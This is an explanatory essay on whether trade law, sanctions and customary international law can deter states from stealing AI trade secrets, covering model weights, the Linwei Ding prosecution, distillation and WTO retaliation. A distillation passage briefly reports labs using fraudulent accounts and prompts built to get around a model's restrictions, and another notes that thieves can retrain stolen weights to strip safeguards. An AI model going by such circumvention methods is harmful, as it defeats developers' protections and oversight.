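# Can international enforcement deter states from stealing commercial AI secrets?

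## What is state theft of AI secrets, and how can rules between states be enforced?

State theft of AI secrets occurs when a foreign government, or someone it supports or leaves unpunished, takes a company's confidential information about artificial intelligence. Most of it is economic espionage, in which a state steals commercial secrets, or supports their theft, to benefit its own companies or economy. The information usually counts as a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patented invention, which is protected even though it has been published, a trade secret keeps its value only while competitors lack it, so one successful theft can do lasting damage.

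A few private companies build the most capable AI models, and some of the people trying to steal from them have a government's resources. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The group ranked a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage by other states as most important. The ranking shows what informed people worry about, but it is not evidence that deterrence would work.

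Inside a country, a company that loses its secrets can sue the thief or call the police. When the thief is a foreign government, no court has general power to compel it and no police force can arrest it. Trade agreements have the same weakness, yet governments keep most of their trade promises most of the time, partly because a country that breaks them can lose the benefits it gets in return. Whether similar pressure could protect AI secrets depends first on what a thief can take.

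### What there is to steal

An AI company holds several kinds of secret, and a thief needs different things to profit from each. Designs for chips and data centres help only someone who can get the chips made and the buildings powered. Training methods, such as which data to use or which settings keep a large run from failing, spare a rival many expensive experiments, but the rival still has to train the model. Source code saves engineering time, though the rival's engineers must usually adapt it to their own machines.

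Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. A thief who copies them gets the model's full capability at once, without paying for the chips, data and staff used to develop it. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off access as it could with a customer who misused the model. But serving a large model to many users takes many advanced chips, so a country short of chips gains less from the theft. A stolen model also loses value as developers release better ones.

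No one can recall stolen weights, either. A government might promise to delete them, but no inspector could rule out another copy on some disk in the country. This is the biggest difference from ordinary trade disputes, where a government can lift an unlawful tariff and its trading partners can see that it has done so. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies for which the US government should prepare. It recommends having protections in place before sufficiently capable systems exist, because a leak or theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond. A penalty imposed after a theft cannot repair the loss, but it can make the stolen model harder to exploit and influence later decisions about whether to steal.

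### Three routes out of a company

In an intrusion, outsiders break into the computers of the company or one of its suppliers and copy files. In insider recruitment, a state uses an employee or contractor who already has access and who takes material for money, ambition or loyalty, or under pressure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists outsiders and insiders as threats to model weights, and calls for security standards that cover the data-centre building as well as the hardware and software inside it.

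Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, needs no access to the developer's files. Someone sends many questions through a product's public interface, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice becomes adversarial when it relies on false accounts or evades access limits. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused China-based AI companies of doing this, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A distiller does not obtain the original weights and has to pay to train a different model, which imitates only some of the original's abilities. The legal position is also less clear than with a break-in, because the company offered those answers to customers.

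Each route leaves different evidence. An insider can be traced through a name, an employment record and perhaps a flight booking. Distillation leaves account details and payment records. An intrusion may leave only technical traces, which investigators can link to rented servers and familiar tools long before they can link them to a government.

### By the state, with its support, or with its tolerance

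A state steals when its own organs commit the theft, as when an intelligence service breaks into a company's network. It supports theft when it pays, directs, equips or rewards private people who steal. It tolerates theft when private thieves act on their own and the authorities could stop or prosecute them but do nothing.

When states use contractors, it is harder to distinguish their own hacking from hacking they support. Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the US government sanctioned a Chinese firm that it said was directly involved in hacking American telecommunications networks. The US attributed the campaign to state-sponsored hackers known as Salt Typhoon, who compromised at least nine telecommunications companies and collected audio and data of high-profile officials. This was political spying, not theft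 of commercial secrets, but a government could use the same arrangement against an AI company.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and whether a state is responsible for it. The proof needed to enforce rules against a government depends on whether it stole the secrets itself, supported the thieves or tolerated them. If it stole them itself, the victim must tie the operation to an official body. If it only supported the thieves, the victim needs evidence of money, instructions or a promised reward. If it tolerated the theft, the victim must show that the government knew, could have acted and did not.

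The promises a government can sensibly make differ in the same way. It can order its intelligence service not to steal foreign companies' secrets, although whether international law already requires this is disputed. For theft by private citizens, it can promise at most to investigate and prosecute, because it cannot guarantee that none of them will ever steal a file.

### What the public record contains

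As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of AI model weights, by a state or anyone else, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. There appears to have been no public confirmation of a theft in the year since.

That absence is weak evidence that AI secrets are safe. A copied file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it may keep quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors. A government that learns of the theft through its own spying may also keep it secret to protect its source. Evidence about deterrence therefore has to come from thefts of other things.

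### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets involved computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

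While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build them an AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen. Under US law, the espionage charge also requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute requires neither, Courthouse News reported.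 Because the espionage counts depended on Ding's intent or knowledge, even a conviction that survived every appeal would have proved little about the conduct of the Chinese state.

The prosecution's evidence on this point came largely from Ding's plans. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes Chinese authorities use to encourage specialists to come and work in the country. He wrote that he would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department also said the evidence showed he intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

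Chhabria did not think this was enough. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. He put off deciding the seven espionage counts, then acquitted Ding of all of them on 20 August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge had seen no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to hand trade secrets to any official. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023, months after the uploads.

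Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10 (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

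The evidence therefore supports theft by a private person for his own company in a country whose government openly offered rewards for expertise like his. Nobody has shown publicly that officials in Shanghai knew where that expertise came from. Prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a foreign government through messages, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In this case they had a named defendant, his files and an 11-day trial, and the judge still found no proven link to the government. Investigators of a remote intrusion would often start with less evidence.

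### Enforcement without a world police force

A criminal court could deal with Ding because he was in California. Lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves or those who profit from the theft are abroad, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. To restrain a government, other governments have to impose consequences themselves.

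Reciprocity is the simplest of these. Each side keeps its promise for as long as the other does. This works when both expect to deal with each other for years and both have something similar to withhold, as when two countries open their markets to each other's goods. Reciprocity works poorly for AI secrets when one country's companies are well ahead. The leader gains little by copying the follower's models, so its threat to steal in return does little to deter the follower. A single theft of model weights could also be worth more to the thief than several years of the other side's restraint.

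Retaliation imposes a different kind of penalty, such as a tariff on the offender's exports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise members to withdraw trade benefits from a member that has not complied with a ruling, and governments also retaliate without its authorisation. They can choose from many targets, so they can retaliate even when the offender has nothing worth stealing back. But retaliation also hurts the country that uses it, because its importers pay more and its exporters may face retaliation in turn.

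A state's reputation can suffer without a formal decision against it. After a broken promise, governments and companies may ask for stronger guarantees next time or take their business elsewhere. But they must first believe the accusation, and theft of secrets is easy to deny. When the United States imposed sanctions connected with the Ding case in October 2026, China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, ABC News reported. A third country that trades with both sides also has good reason not to decide who is right.

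Exclusion takes away something the offender has only with others' consent, such as access to a large market, a research partnership or a supply of advanced chips. It hurts less if the offender can get the same thing elsewhere. A country that acts alone may simply lose the business to a competitor.

Governments can also put pressure on firms that profit from a theft. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) authorises US sanctions on foreign persons for significant theft of trade secrets, including those who knowingly benefited from it, according to *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). The October sanctions used this law against Zhisuan, against MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and against three entities linked to MiraclePlus.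 According to the Treasury listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), the sanctions on one of the MiraclePlus funds block all its property, prohibit every transaction with it except the import of goods, and restrict lending to it by US financial institutions.

Two months earlier, a federal judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government. The sanctions could still go ahead, because PAIPA sanctions depend on who took part in a theft or gained from it, and the executive branch decides this without a jury. That is an advantage when a state's role is unclear. Sanctions are less useful against an intelligence service that keeps a stolen model for its own use or passes it to a company with no American business.

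### Punishment and denial

These tools mostly work as deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an act by threatening costs afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose a government is considering a theft that would be worth *B* to it, would cost *k* to attempt and would succeed with probability *s*. Suppose also that with probability *q* the victim identifies the culprit and actually imposes a penalty of size *P*. The attempt looks worthwhile when

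*s* × *B* − *k* > *q* × *P*.

Better security lowers *s* and raises *k*. Threats affect the right-hand side, where the size of the penalty is multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so doubling the penalty achieves nothing if the chance of attribution halves. All the quantities are the would-be thief's own estimates, so a victim with excellent evidence and a firm intention to impose the penalty won't deter a government that doubts either.

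Denial has the advantage that it doesn't require attribution. A well-protected data centre stops both intelligence officers and freelance thieves, and nobody has to establish which of them a government was backing. Gekker and colleagues include several such measures in their top ten, alongside the deterrence strategy. One is confidential computing, which uses sealed areas of a chip to protect weights even while a model is running, and another is a tamper-resistant hardware module that stores them. These measures cost money and can slow research, and a company deciding how much to spend will naturally weigh its own losses rather than the country's. They also do little against distillation, since a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers.

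The two approaches can reinforce each other. An intruder who needs months inside a network, or help from several employees, has more chances to leave the evidence that a later penalty depends on. If weak security allows a quick and quiet theft, the victim may be unable to identify anyone to punish.

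## Does international law forbid a government to steal foreign commercial secrets?

International law has no general rule against stealing commercial secrets. Fidler (2013), in *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, found no treaty that prohibits economic espionage, although many countries make it a crime at home. Treaties on war and diplomatic relations protect some captured spies but do not seriously limit spying. A country that catches a foreign diplomat stealing trade secrets can usually only expel the diplomat.

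Some international rules are customary, meaning they arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. A victim state could argue that espionage breaches the customary rule on sovereignty, which gives a state exclusive authority over its own territory, or the rule of non-intervention, which forbids coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Fidler dismissed both arguments on the grounds that states had accepted one another's spying for so long that no one could seriously make either. Governments have since taken more varied positions on hacking.

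### Whether copying a file breaches sovereignty

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments by how much harm they require before they treat an intrusion as a breach of international law. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory as a breach. The African Union represents 55 states, which have mostly been targets of hacking. Austria extended the principle to industrial espionage in 2024.

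Japan and most Western governments set a higher threshold for a violation of sovereignty. They look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber operations and international law that experts wrote under the auspices of a NATO-accredited centre, uses the same test. The United Kingdom doesn't accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and relies on the principle of non-intervention instead. The United States has avoided choosing, and in 2021 said only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

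Theft of model weights falls below most of these thresholds because it doesn't shut down the developer's servers, break anything, or force a government to change a decision. The African Union's position makes the theft unlawful as soon as the intruder enters the servers. The British position makes it hard to call the theft unlawful at all, and the American position offers no clear basis for doing so.

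Kurosaki argues that AI is making high thresholds awkward for the governments that wanted them. Britain and the United States kept the law loose so that their own agencies could enter foreign networks, and now they have AI systems they want to protect from similar intrusions. The Biden administration introduced the first export controls on advanced model weights, though the US government rescinded the rule in May 2025. Pax Silica, a declaration that the State Department launched in December 2025, commits its 24 current signatories to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki expects such interests to push customary law towards the African Union's position.

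So far this is a forecast. His evidence is mainly national policies and political declarations, and he concedes that domestic legislation does not by itself show what a state believes international law requires. He names no government that has lowered its threshold because of AI. His reply to the objection that everybody spies is stronger. He notes that the International Court of Justice explained in its *Nicaragua* judgment that a breach does not weaken a customary rule unless the offender claims a right to act as it did. China has denied the 2015 theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and has never claimed a right to take them. But governments deny spying whether or not they think it illegal, so a denial is weak evidence that a government accepts the rule.

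### Spying for security and spying for companies

The United States regards spying for national security as normal, even when the target is a foreign company, but condemns spying that gives secrets to domestic companies for commercial gain. Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama issued in January 2014, allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only for national security, and not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

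Kurosaki recalls that a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft of the personnel records "honorable espionage work". The National Security Agency had itself broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, Malawer (2015) expected the US government to defend that operation by saying that it served national security and that no commercial information went to private industry. He thought the operation still weakened American complaints.

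When Fidler wrote in 2013, many countries, including China, saw no difference between spying for national security and spying to help companies. They also thought the United States spied too much itself to lecture others. China accepted a version of the American distinction in its 2015 understanding with Washington, but that was a political commitment, not a treaty. A country whose companies already lead gives up the least by accepting this distinction.

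AI makes the American line between spying for national security and spying for commercial gain harder to apply. The same model weights can answer customers' questions or help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's software. The US accepts in principle that a foreign intelligence service may copy them for military use, and the service crosses the line only when it passes a copy to a company. When the US government calls model weights a national security asset, it also makes them look more like a legitimate target for foreign intelligence services.

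### What TRIPS requires

The main global rules on trade secrets are in trade law. Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement that sets minimum standards for intellectual property, covers what it calls undisclosed information. It builds on the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents, trademarks and related rights. Article 10*bis* of the convention requires each member country to give nationals of the others effective protection against unfair competition, which it defines as any act of competition contrary to honest practices in industrial or commercial matters.

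Article 39 applies this idea to secrets. Companies and individuals must be able to prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using their information without consent in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices. The information qualifies if:

- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret; and
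- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under a footnote, dishonest practices include breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing others to commit either. The footnote also covers third parties who acquire a secret when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that somebody obtained it that way.

Unpublished model weights should meet all three conditions unless the developer guarded them carelessly, but weights that a company has released for anyone to download do not. Article 39 requires governments to give owners a legal remedy against those who take their secrets, but it does not expressly forbid governments to take those secrets themselves. It is also not obvious that an intelligence service breaking into a foreign network is committing an "act of competition".

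### The argument over suing China

In 2015 Malawer, a professor of law and international trade at George Mason University, urged the United States to take China to the WTO anyway. He relied on TRIPS Article 3, which requires each member to treat other members' nationals no less favourably than its own in protecting intellectual property. He thought the article clearly covers a government that obtains a foreign company's secrets on its own soil and gives them to domestic firms. He argued that it also covers secrets stolen abroad, because domestic firms still benefit at home and foreign firms doing business there are still treated worse.

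He also saw practical advantages in a WTO case. The burden of proof is lighter than in a criminal trial, and a ruling from international jurists would carry more weight abroad than an American indictment. Governments settle many WTO disputes during the consultations that come before litigation, so even a doubtful claim might start a useful negotiation.

Fidler had already argued against using the WTO in Arms Control Law's *Why the WTO is not an Appropriate Venue* (2013). WTO members accept duties to protect intellectual property within their own territory. He agreed that China would violate TRIPS if it took a foreign company's secrets inside China and passed them to a competitor. But the espionage that worried the US government took place in the United States, and no WTO rule obliged China to protect information there or to stop its nationals from spying there. Many members besides China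 would resist amending TRIPS to cover such espionage.

He also doubted that the United States could prove its case in public. It would have to show that the Chinese government was legally responsible for the theft, and presenting the best evidence might expose how American intelligence agencies work. A private security company's report might not be an adequate substitute. Malawer answered that the WTO's standard of proof is lower, but that doesn't help a complainant that cannot show its evidence at all. Malawer admitted that the hardest part would be tracing the intrusion, the information taken and its delivery to Chinese companies.

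Malawer's reply on territory is better than Fidler allowed. Malawer focuses on where the thief benefits, and a thief who wants to sell services based on a stolen model must use it somewhere. But his argument, as worded, depends on foreign firms doing business in the thief's country, so an AI developer that sells nothing in China would struggle to show that China treats it worse there than its Chinese rivals.

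Article 39 may offer a firmer argument about the use of secrets after they are stolen. If a Chinese company runs stolen weights in China and knows where they came from, China must give the owner a way to stop that use. If a Chinese court refused to hear the claim because the government had supplied the weights, China would arguably be in breach on its own territory. This is an inference from the text, and no WTO panel has decided such a claim. The argument also would not cover an intelligence service that kept the model for itself.

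### The 2025 award against China

In July 2025 a WTO arbitration weakened the territorial objection. The case, *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, concerned standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet a technical standard. Patent owners and manufacturers often sue each other over royalties in several countries at once. Chinese courts had ordered some owners not to start, continue or enforce cases outside China, and could fine them daily if they disobeyed. The European Union (EU) complained that these anti-suit injunctions stopped owners from using their European patents.

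China argued, much as Fidler would have expected, that TRIPS concerns only the protection that each member provides within its own territory. A WTO panel agreed. The EU appealed to three arbitrators, under an arrangement that some members use because the WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions. The arbitrators reversed the panel on this point in an award that the WTO (2025) published on 21 July.

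The arbitrators started from the opening words of TRIPS Article 1.1, under which members "shall give effect to the provisions of this Agreement". They read this as a continuing duty to keep the agreement working, which a member does not meet just by passing a law once. TRIPS works through separate national systems, each protecting rights in its own territory, and those systems cannot function if one member may frustrate the protection that another grants. The arbitrators also relied on Article 7, which calls for a balance of rights and obligations. They concluded that each member must apply TRIPS at home without frustrating other members' systems for protecting and enforcing intellectual property.

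They did not treat this as a separate duty. They wrote that Article 1.1 has to be read together with one of the agreement's operative provisions, in this case Article 28 on patent owners' rights. China's policy breached the two articles together because it kept patent owners from exercising their exclusive rights abroad and from negotiating licences on normal terms. The EU's claims under two other articles, on injunctions and enforcement procedures, failed.

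The arbitrators did not discuss espionage, so applying their reasoning to it is an inference. The natural way to do so would be to substitute Article 39 for Article 28. The United States gives companies a right to prevent others from acquiring their secrets, and a foreign government that copies them defeats the purpose of that right. Theft may do more damage than an injunction, since a secret can lose its legal protection once it becomes widely known.

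There are good reasons not to extend this reasoning to theft. The Chinese injunctions prevented owners from going to foreign courts, whereas theft violates a right but leaves the courts open, as the Ding prosecution showed. If every violation counted as frustrating the system, TRIPS would become a general ban on infringement abroad, and the arbitrators agreed with China that TRIPS creates no supranational system for enforcing private rights across borders. State theft would also be harder to prove. The EU could establish an unwritten Chinese policy from court decisions and public endorsements by the Supreme People's Court, but a secret hacking programme leaves no such evidence.

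A case would be stronger if the state had also obstructed the victim's lawsuit. If Chinese courts ordered an American developer to drop its American lawsuit over stolen weights, the dispute would closely resemble the patent case. Theft alone would be much harder to bring within the award.

The award also has limited authority. Trimble (2025), in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict-of-Laws Rules in Intellectual Property Cases*, points out that it binds only the EU and China and that later panels may read Article 1.1 differently. She still thinks the award's reasoning could affect many rules about which country's courts and laws govern intellectual property disputes.

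Some critics think the arbitrators were wrong altogether. In *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance and national autonomy* (2026), Nirmalya Syam of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that "give effect" refers only to domestic implementation. He points out that China's injunctions restrained patent owners but did not stop any other government from keeping its own laws and courts available. He fears that companies will use the arbitrators' reasoning to attack public-interest policies. For example, if one country caps the price of a medicine and another uses that price to set its own, the manufacturer might say that the first country has frustrated its rights in the second.

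Syam also accuses the arbitrators of turning Article 1.1 into an independent source of obligation, but this is hard to reconcile with their insistence on linking it to Article 28. His textual objection is more serious, and it would apply even more strongly to espionage, which is further from anything in the text of TRIPS. The award weakens Fidler's territorial argument, but it does not give the United States a claim it could expect to win.

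### Complaints that need no breach

WTO law also lets a member complain without showing that anyone broke a rule. In a non-violation complaint, a member argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from an agreement. Malawer cites a 2014 article in which Christina Skinner proposed using such complaints against Chinese cyber espionage. At the time, WTO members had agreed not to bring them under TRIPS, and they kept renewing that moratorium until their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without an extension on 30 March 2026.

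The United States and Switzerland maintain that the complaints became available as soon as the moratorium lapsed. The South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), by Viviana Munoz Tellez and Syam, argues that TRIPS Article 64.3 first requires a consensus decision on the scope and procedures of such complaints, which members have never reached. Most members, including the EU, Japan and Canada, have long shared that view. The disagreement seems to remain unsettled. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day General Council meeting this autumn produced nothing concrete.

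A government can therefore file a complaint now, but a panel might refuse to hear it. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, believes members have the right to file but would find it very hard to win, because TRIPS sets minimum standards and makes no specific market-access promises against which to measure a lost benefit. Nobody has litigated such a case to the end.

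A complaint about espionage could also fail because the spying was foreseeable. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) describes an earlier WTO panel's ruling that the complainant must not have been able to anticipate the measure when it negotiated the benefit. The United States passed its Economic Espionage Act in 1996, five years before China joined the WTO, so it could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect spying. Even a successful complaint would bring limited relief because, as Gervais notes, these complaints aim for a mutually satisfactory adjustment, usually compensation, and not withdrawal of the measure.

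### Why it matters whether the theft is illegal

A government can respond to theft without proving that it was unlawful, but it has fewer options. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats, and does not require the other state to have broken the law. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. If the theft broke no rule, a government that suspends a treaty obligation in response is itself breaking international law.

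Even after a breach, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the offender stop or make amends. They can't be used purely as punishment, which makes them harder to use for deterrence. A victim of weight theft could demand that the thief delete every copy and pay compensation, and keep its countermeasures in place while the thief refused. But if the victim can't verify deletion, the two sides may never agree on when the countermeasures should end.

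Whether a response counts as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, depends partly on what the victim state has promised the state that stole from it. Refusing a visa or cancelling a research programme is retorsion if no agreement guarantees it. A tariff above the ceiling that a country has accepted at the WTO breaks an obligation, even if the other state has behaved badly. WTO members are supposed to go through the organization before imposing such a tariff in retaliation. Export controls on chips can raise a similar problem, since WTO rules prohibit most restrictions on exports.

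Kurosaki counts sanctions as retorsion and calls such measures "lawful but often inadequate". Allies can impose them in parallel under their own laws, as Western governments often do. But no single sanction amounts to a shared finding that the theft violated international law, and he thinks any joint response beyond retorsion would require such a finding. The US government has left itself without the legal position needed to support one.

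### The security exceptions

A government that wants to use a tariff without first winning a case can invoke national security. Article XXI of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". TRIPS Article 73 contains the same exception for intellectual property. A country that relies on either exception does not have to show that the other side broke any rule.

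In 2013 Fidler reported that many experts thought WTO panels could not overrule a government that claimed the security exception. Panels have since rejected that view. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and gave armed conflict, heightened tension and general instability surrounding a state as examples. In 2022 another panel found that worldwide overcapacity in steel did not justify American metal tariffs under the exception. The United States appealed, and insists that each member is the judge of its own security.

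Theft of model weights that could help an attacker break into power grids would make a better security argument than cheap steel, but it is uncertain whether a panel would call one theft an emergency in international relations. Other states could also invoke the exception. Fidler warned that China could cite American cyber espionage to restrict American exports on the same basis, and that trade measures between the two might escalate without reducing the spying.

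A state that steals secrets would have more trouble using the exception as a defence. Malawer thought China could hardly describe the theft of commercial information as part of its essential security interests. A 2020 panel ruling under TRIPS Article 73 gives him some support. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's rupture with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between that and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari company's channels. By similar reasoning, a government might more easily justify stealing a model for its army than stealing one to give to a start-up.

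The same articles let a member withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could therefore protect its intelligence sources in a WTO case, but it would still have to prove the theft with the evidence it did disclose.

### Whether distillation takes a secret at all

All of this assumes that somebody has taken a trade secret. Copying unpublished weights clearly counts as taking one. Distillation probably doesn't, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), because the distiller sees only what the model returns, and anyone with an account can get similar answers. Copyright doesn't cover distillation either, since an AI system cannot be an author under US law and the distiller never copies the developer's code. Patents don't fit distillation any better than copyright does.

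Sokhansanj takes seriously the argument that the scale of copying changes the legal analysis. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some used prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. But those quotes came from a proprietary database that the defendants had allegedly reassembled in part, and the case also involved copied code. Sokhansanj would view distillation differently if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, but he knows of no evidence that they have.

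Michael Ng, a lawyer at Kobre & Kim, takes the opposing view in the firm's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026). He argues that courts judge secrecy in its commercial context, and that wide access does not destroy secrecy if contracts and technical safeguards keep the disclosures confidential. He advises developers to prohibit distillation expressly in their terms of use. His firm offers to bring claims over distillation for clients, and its summary does not name the recent cases he relies on.

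Article 39 partly supports Ng's argument, but for now Sokhansanj's is stronger. The article's footnote treats breach of contract as a dishonest practice, so a distiller who breaks the terms of use may well have acted dishonestly. The information must also be secret, however, and a contract cannot easily keep an answer secret when millions of customers can get it by asking.

He finds a clearer wrong in how distillers gain access. Using false identities to return after a developer has cut off access may violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although breaking a website's terms alone generally does not. The Act helps American prosecutors and companies more than it helps American diplomats, because TRIPS contains no rule on false accounts and a government complaining at the WTO about distillation would still have to identify the secret that somebody took.

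## How does WTO retaliation work, and when does it change a government's conduct?

The most a government can get by winning a WTO case is permission to withdraw trade benefits it had promised the loser, usually by raising tariffs. It receives no damages, and the WTO cannot fine the loser. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out these rules, which apply to TRIPS as well as to the agreements on goods and services.

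Companies cannot bring WTO cases, so they lobby a government to complain for them (Van den Bossche, 2020, *The TRIPS Agreement and WTO Dispute Settlement*). An AI developer would first have to convince its own government that the stolen weights were worth a trade dispute. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, adds that a complaint can cover almost any act or omission attributable to another member, including unwritten policies and the conduct of private people for whom the state is responsible.

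### From complaint to retaliation

A dispute begins with consultations. If these have not settled it after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally three people who are not nationals of either side. The panel decides the facts and the law. It can ask the accused government for information, and WTO members are supposed to answer "promptly and fully", but it cannot search an office or make an official testify. Its report should appear within nine months of the panel's creation. Either side can then appeal on points of law, and the appeal should take no more than 90 days.

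A report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat, adopts it. Adoption is nearly automatic, because only a consensus against the report can stop it and the winner would have to join that consensus. Members authorise retaliation by the same rule.

The loser must then change the offending measure at once or, if that is impracticable, within a "reasonable period", with a guideline of at most 15 months. If the sides disagree about whether the changes go far enough, the dispute goes back to the original panel where possible. A loser that still has not complied must negotiate over compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, but it does not have to agree to any. After 20 days without a deal, the winner can request permission to retaliate. If the loser objects to the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal.

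All this would take about two and a half years under the timetable in the rules, but real disputes take longer. The EU asked for consultations over China's patent injunctions on 18 February 2022, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*, and the arbitrators' award came almost three and a half years later. Brazil waited seven years for permission to retaliate over American cotton subsidies. AI developers would have replaced a stolen model many times in that period.

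### Equal to the harm, and only for the future

Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the breach causes the complainant, regardless of what the offender gained. Harm normally counts only from the end of the reasonable period for compliance, so a government that complies by then keeps whatever it gained before.

Suppose the use of a stolen model costs the victim's economy $2 billion a year, and the reasonable period ends three years after the theft. If the thief stops on the last permitted day, it faces no retaliation, although the victim has lost $6 billion. If it continues for another two years, the victim can withdraw benefits worth at most $4 billion, against total losses of $10 billion. In the earlier comparison of punishment with denial, *P* is zero for a government that complies on the last day, and better attribution cannot make up for that.

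These limits make sense for tariffs, subsidies and regulations, because retaliation is meant to restore the balance of benefits and get the losing government to comply. A government can't repeal a completed theft, so a complainant would have to challenge the continuing use of the stolen model weights.

WTO adjudicators have occasionally gone further in cases about subsidies. In 2000 a panel told Australia to recover a grant it had already paid to a maker of car leather. Several governments objected, including the United States, which had brought the case, and no panel has repeated the order. In 2003 arbitrators added 20 per cent to the amount of retaliation allowed to Brazil over Canadian aircraft subsidies, because Canada had indicated that it would keep the subsidy. The arbitrators could do this because the subsidies agreement allows "appropriate" countermeasures against prohibited subsidies,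 but TRIPS has no similar clause.

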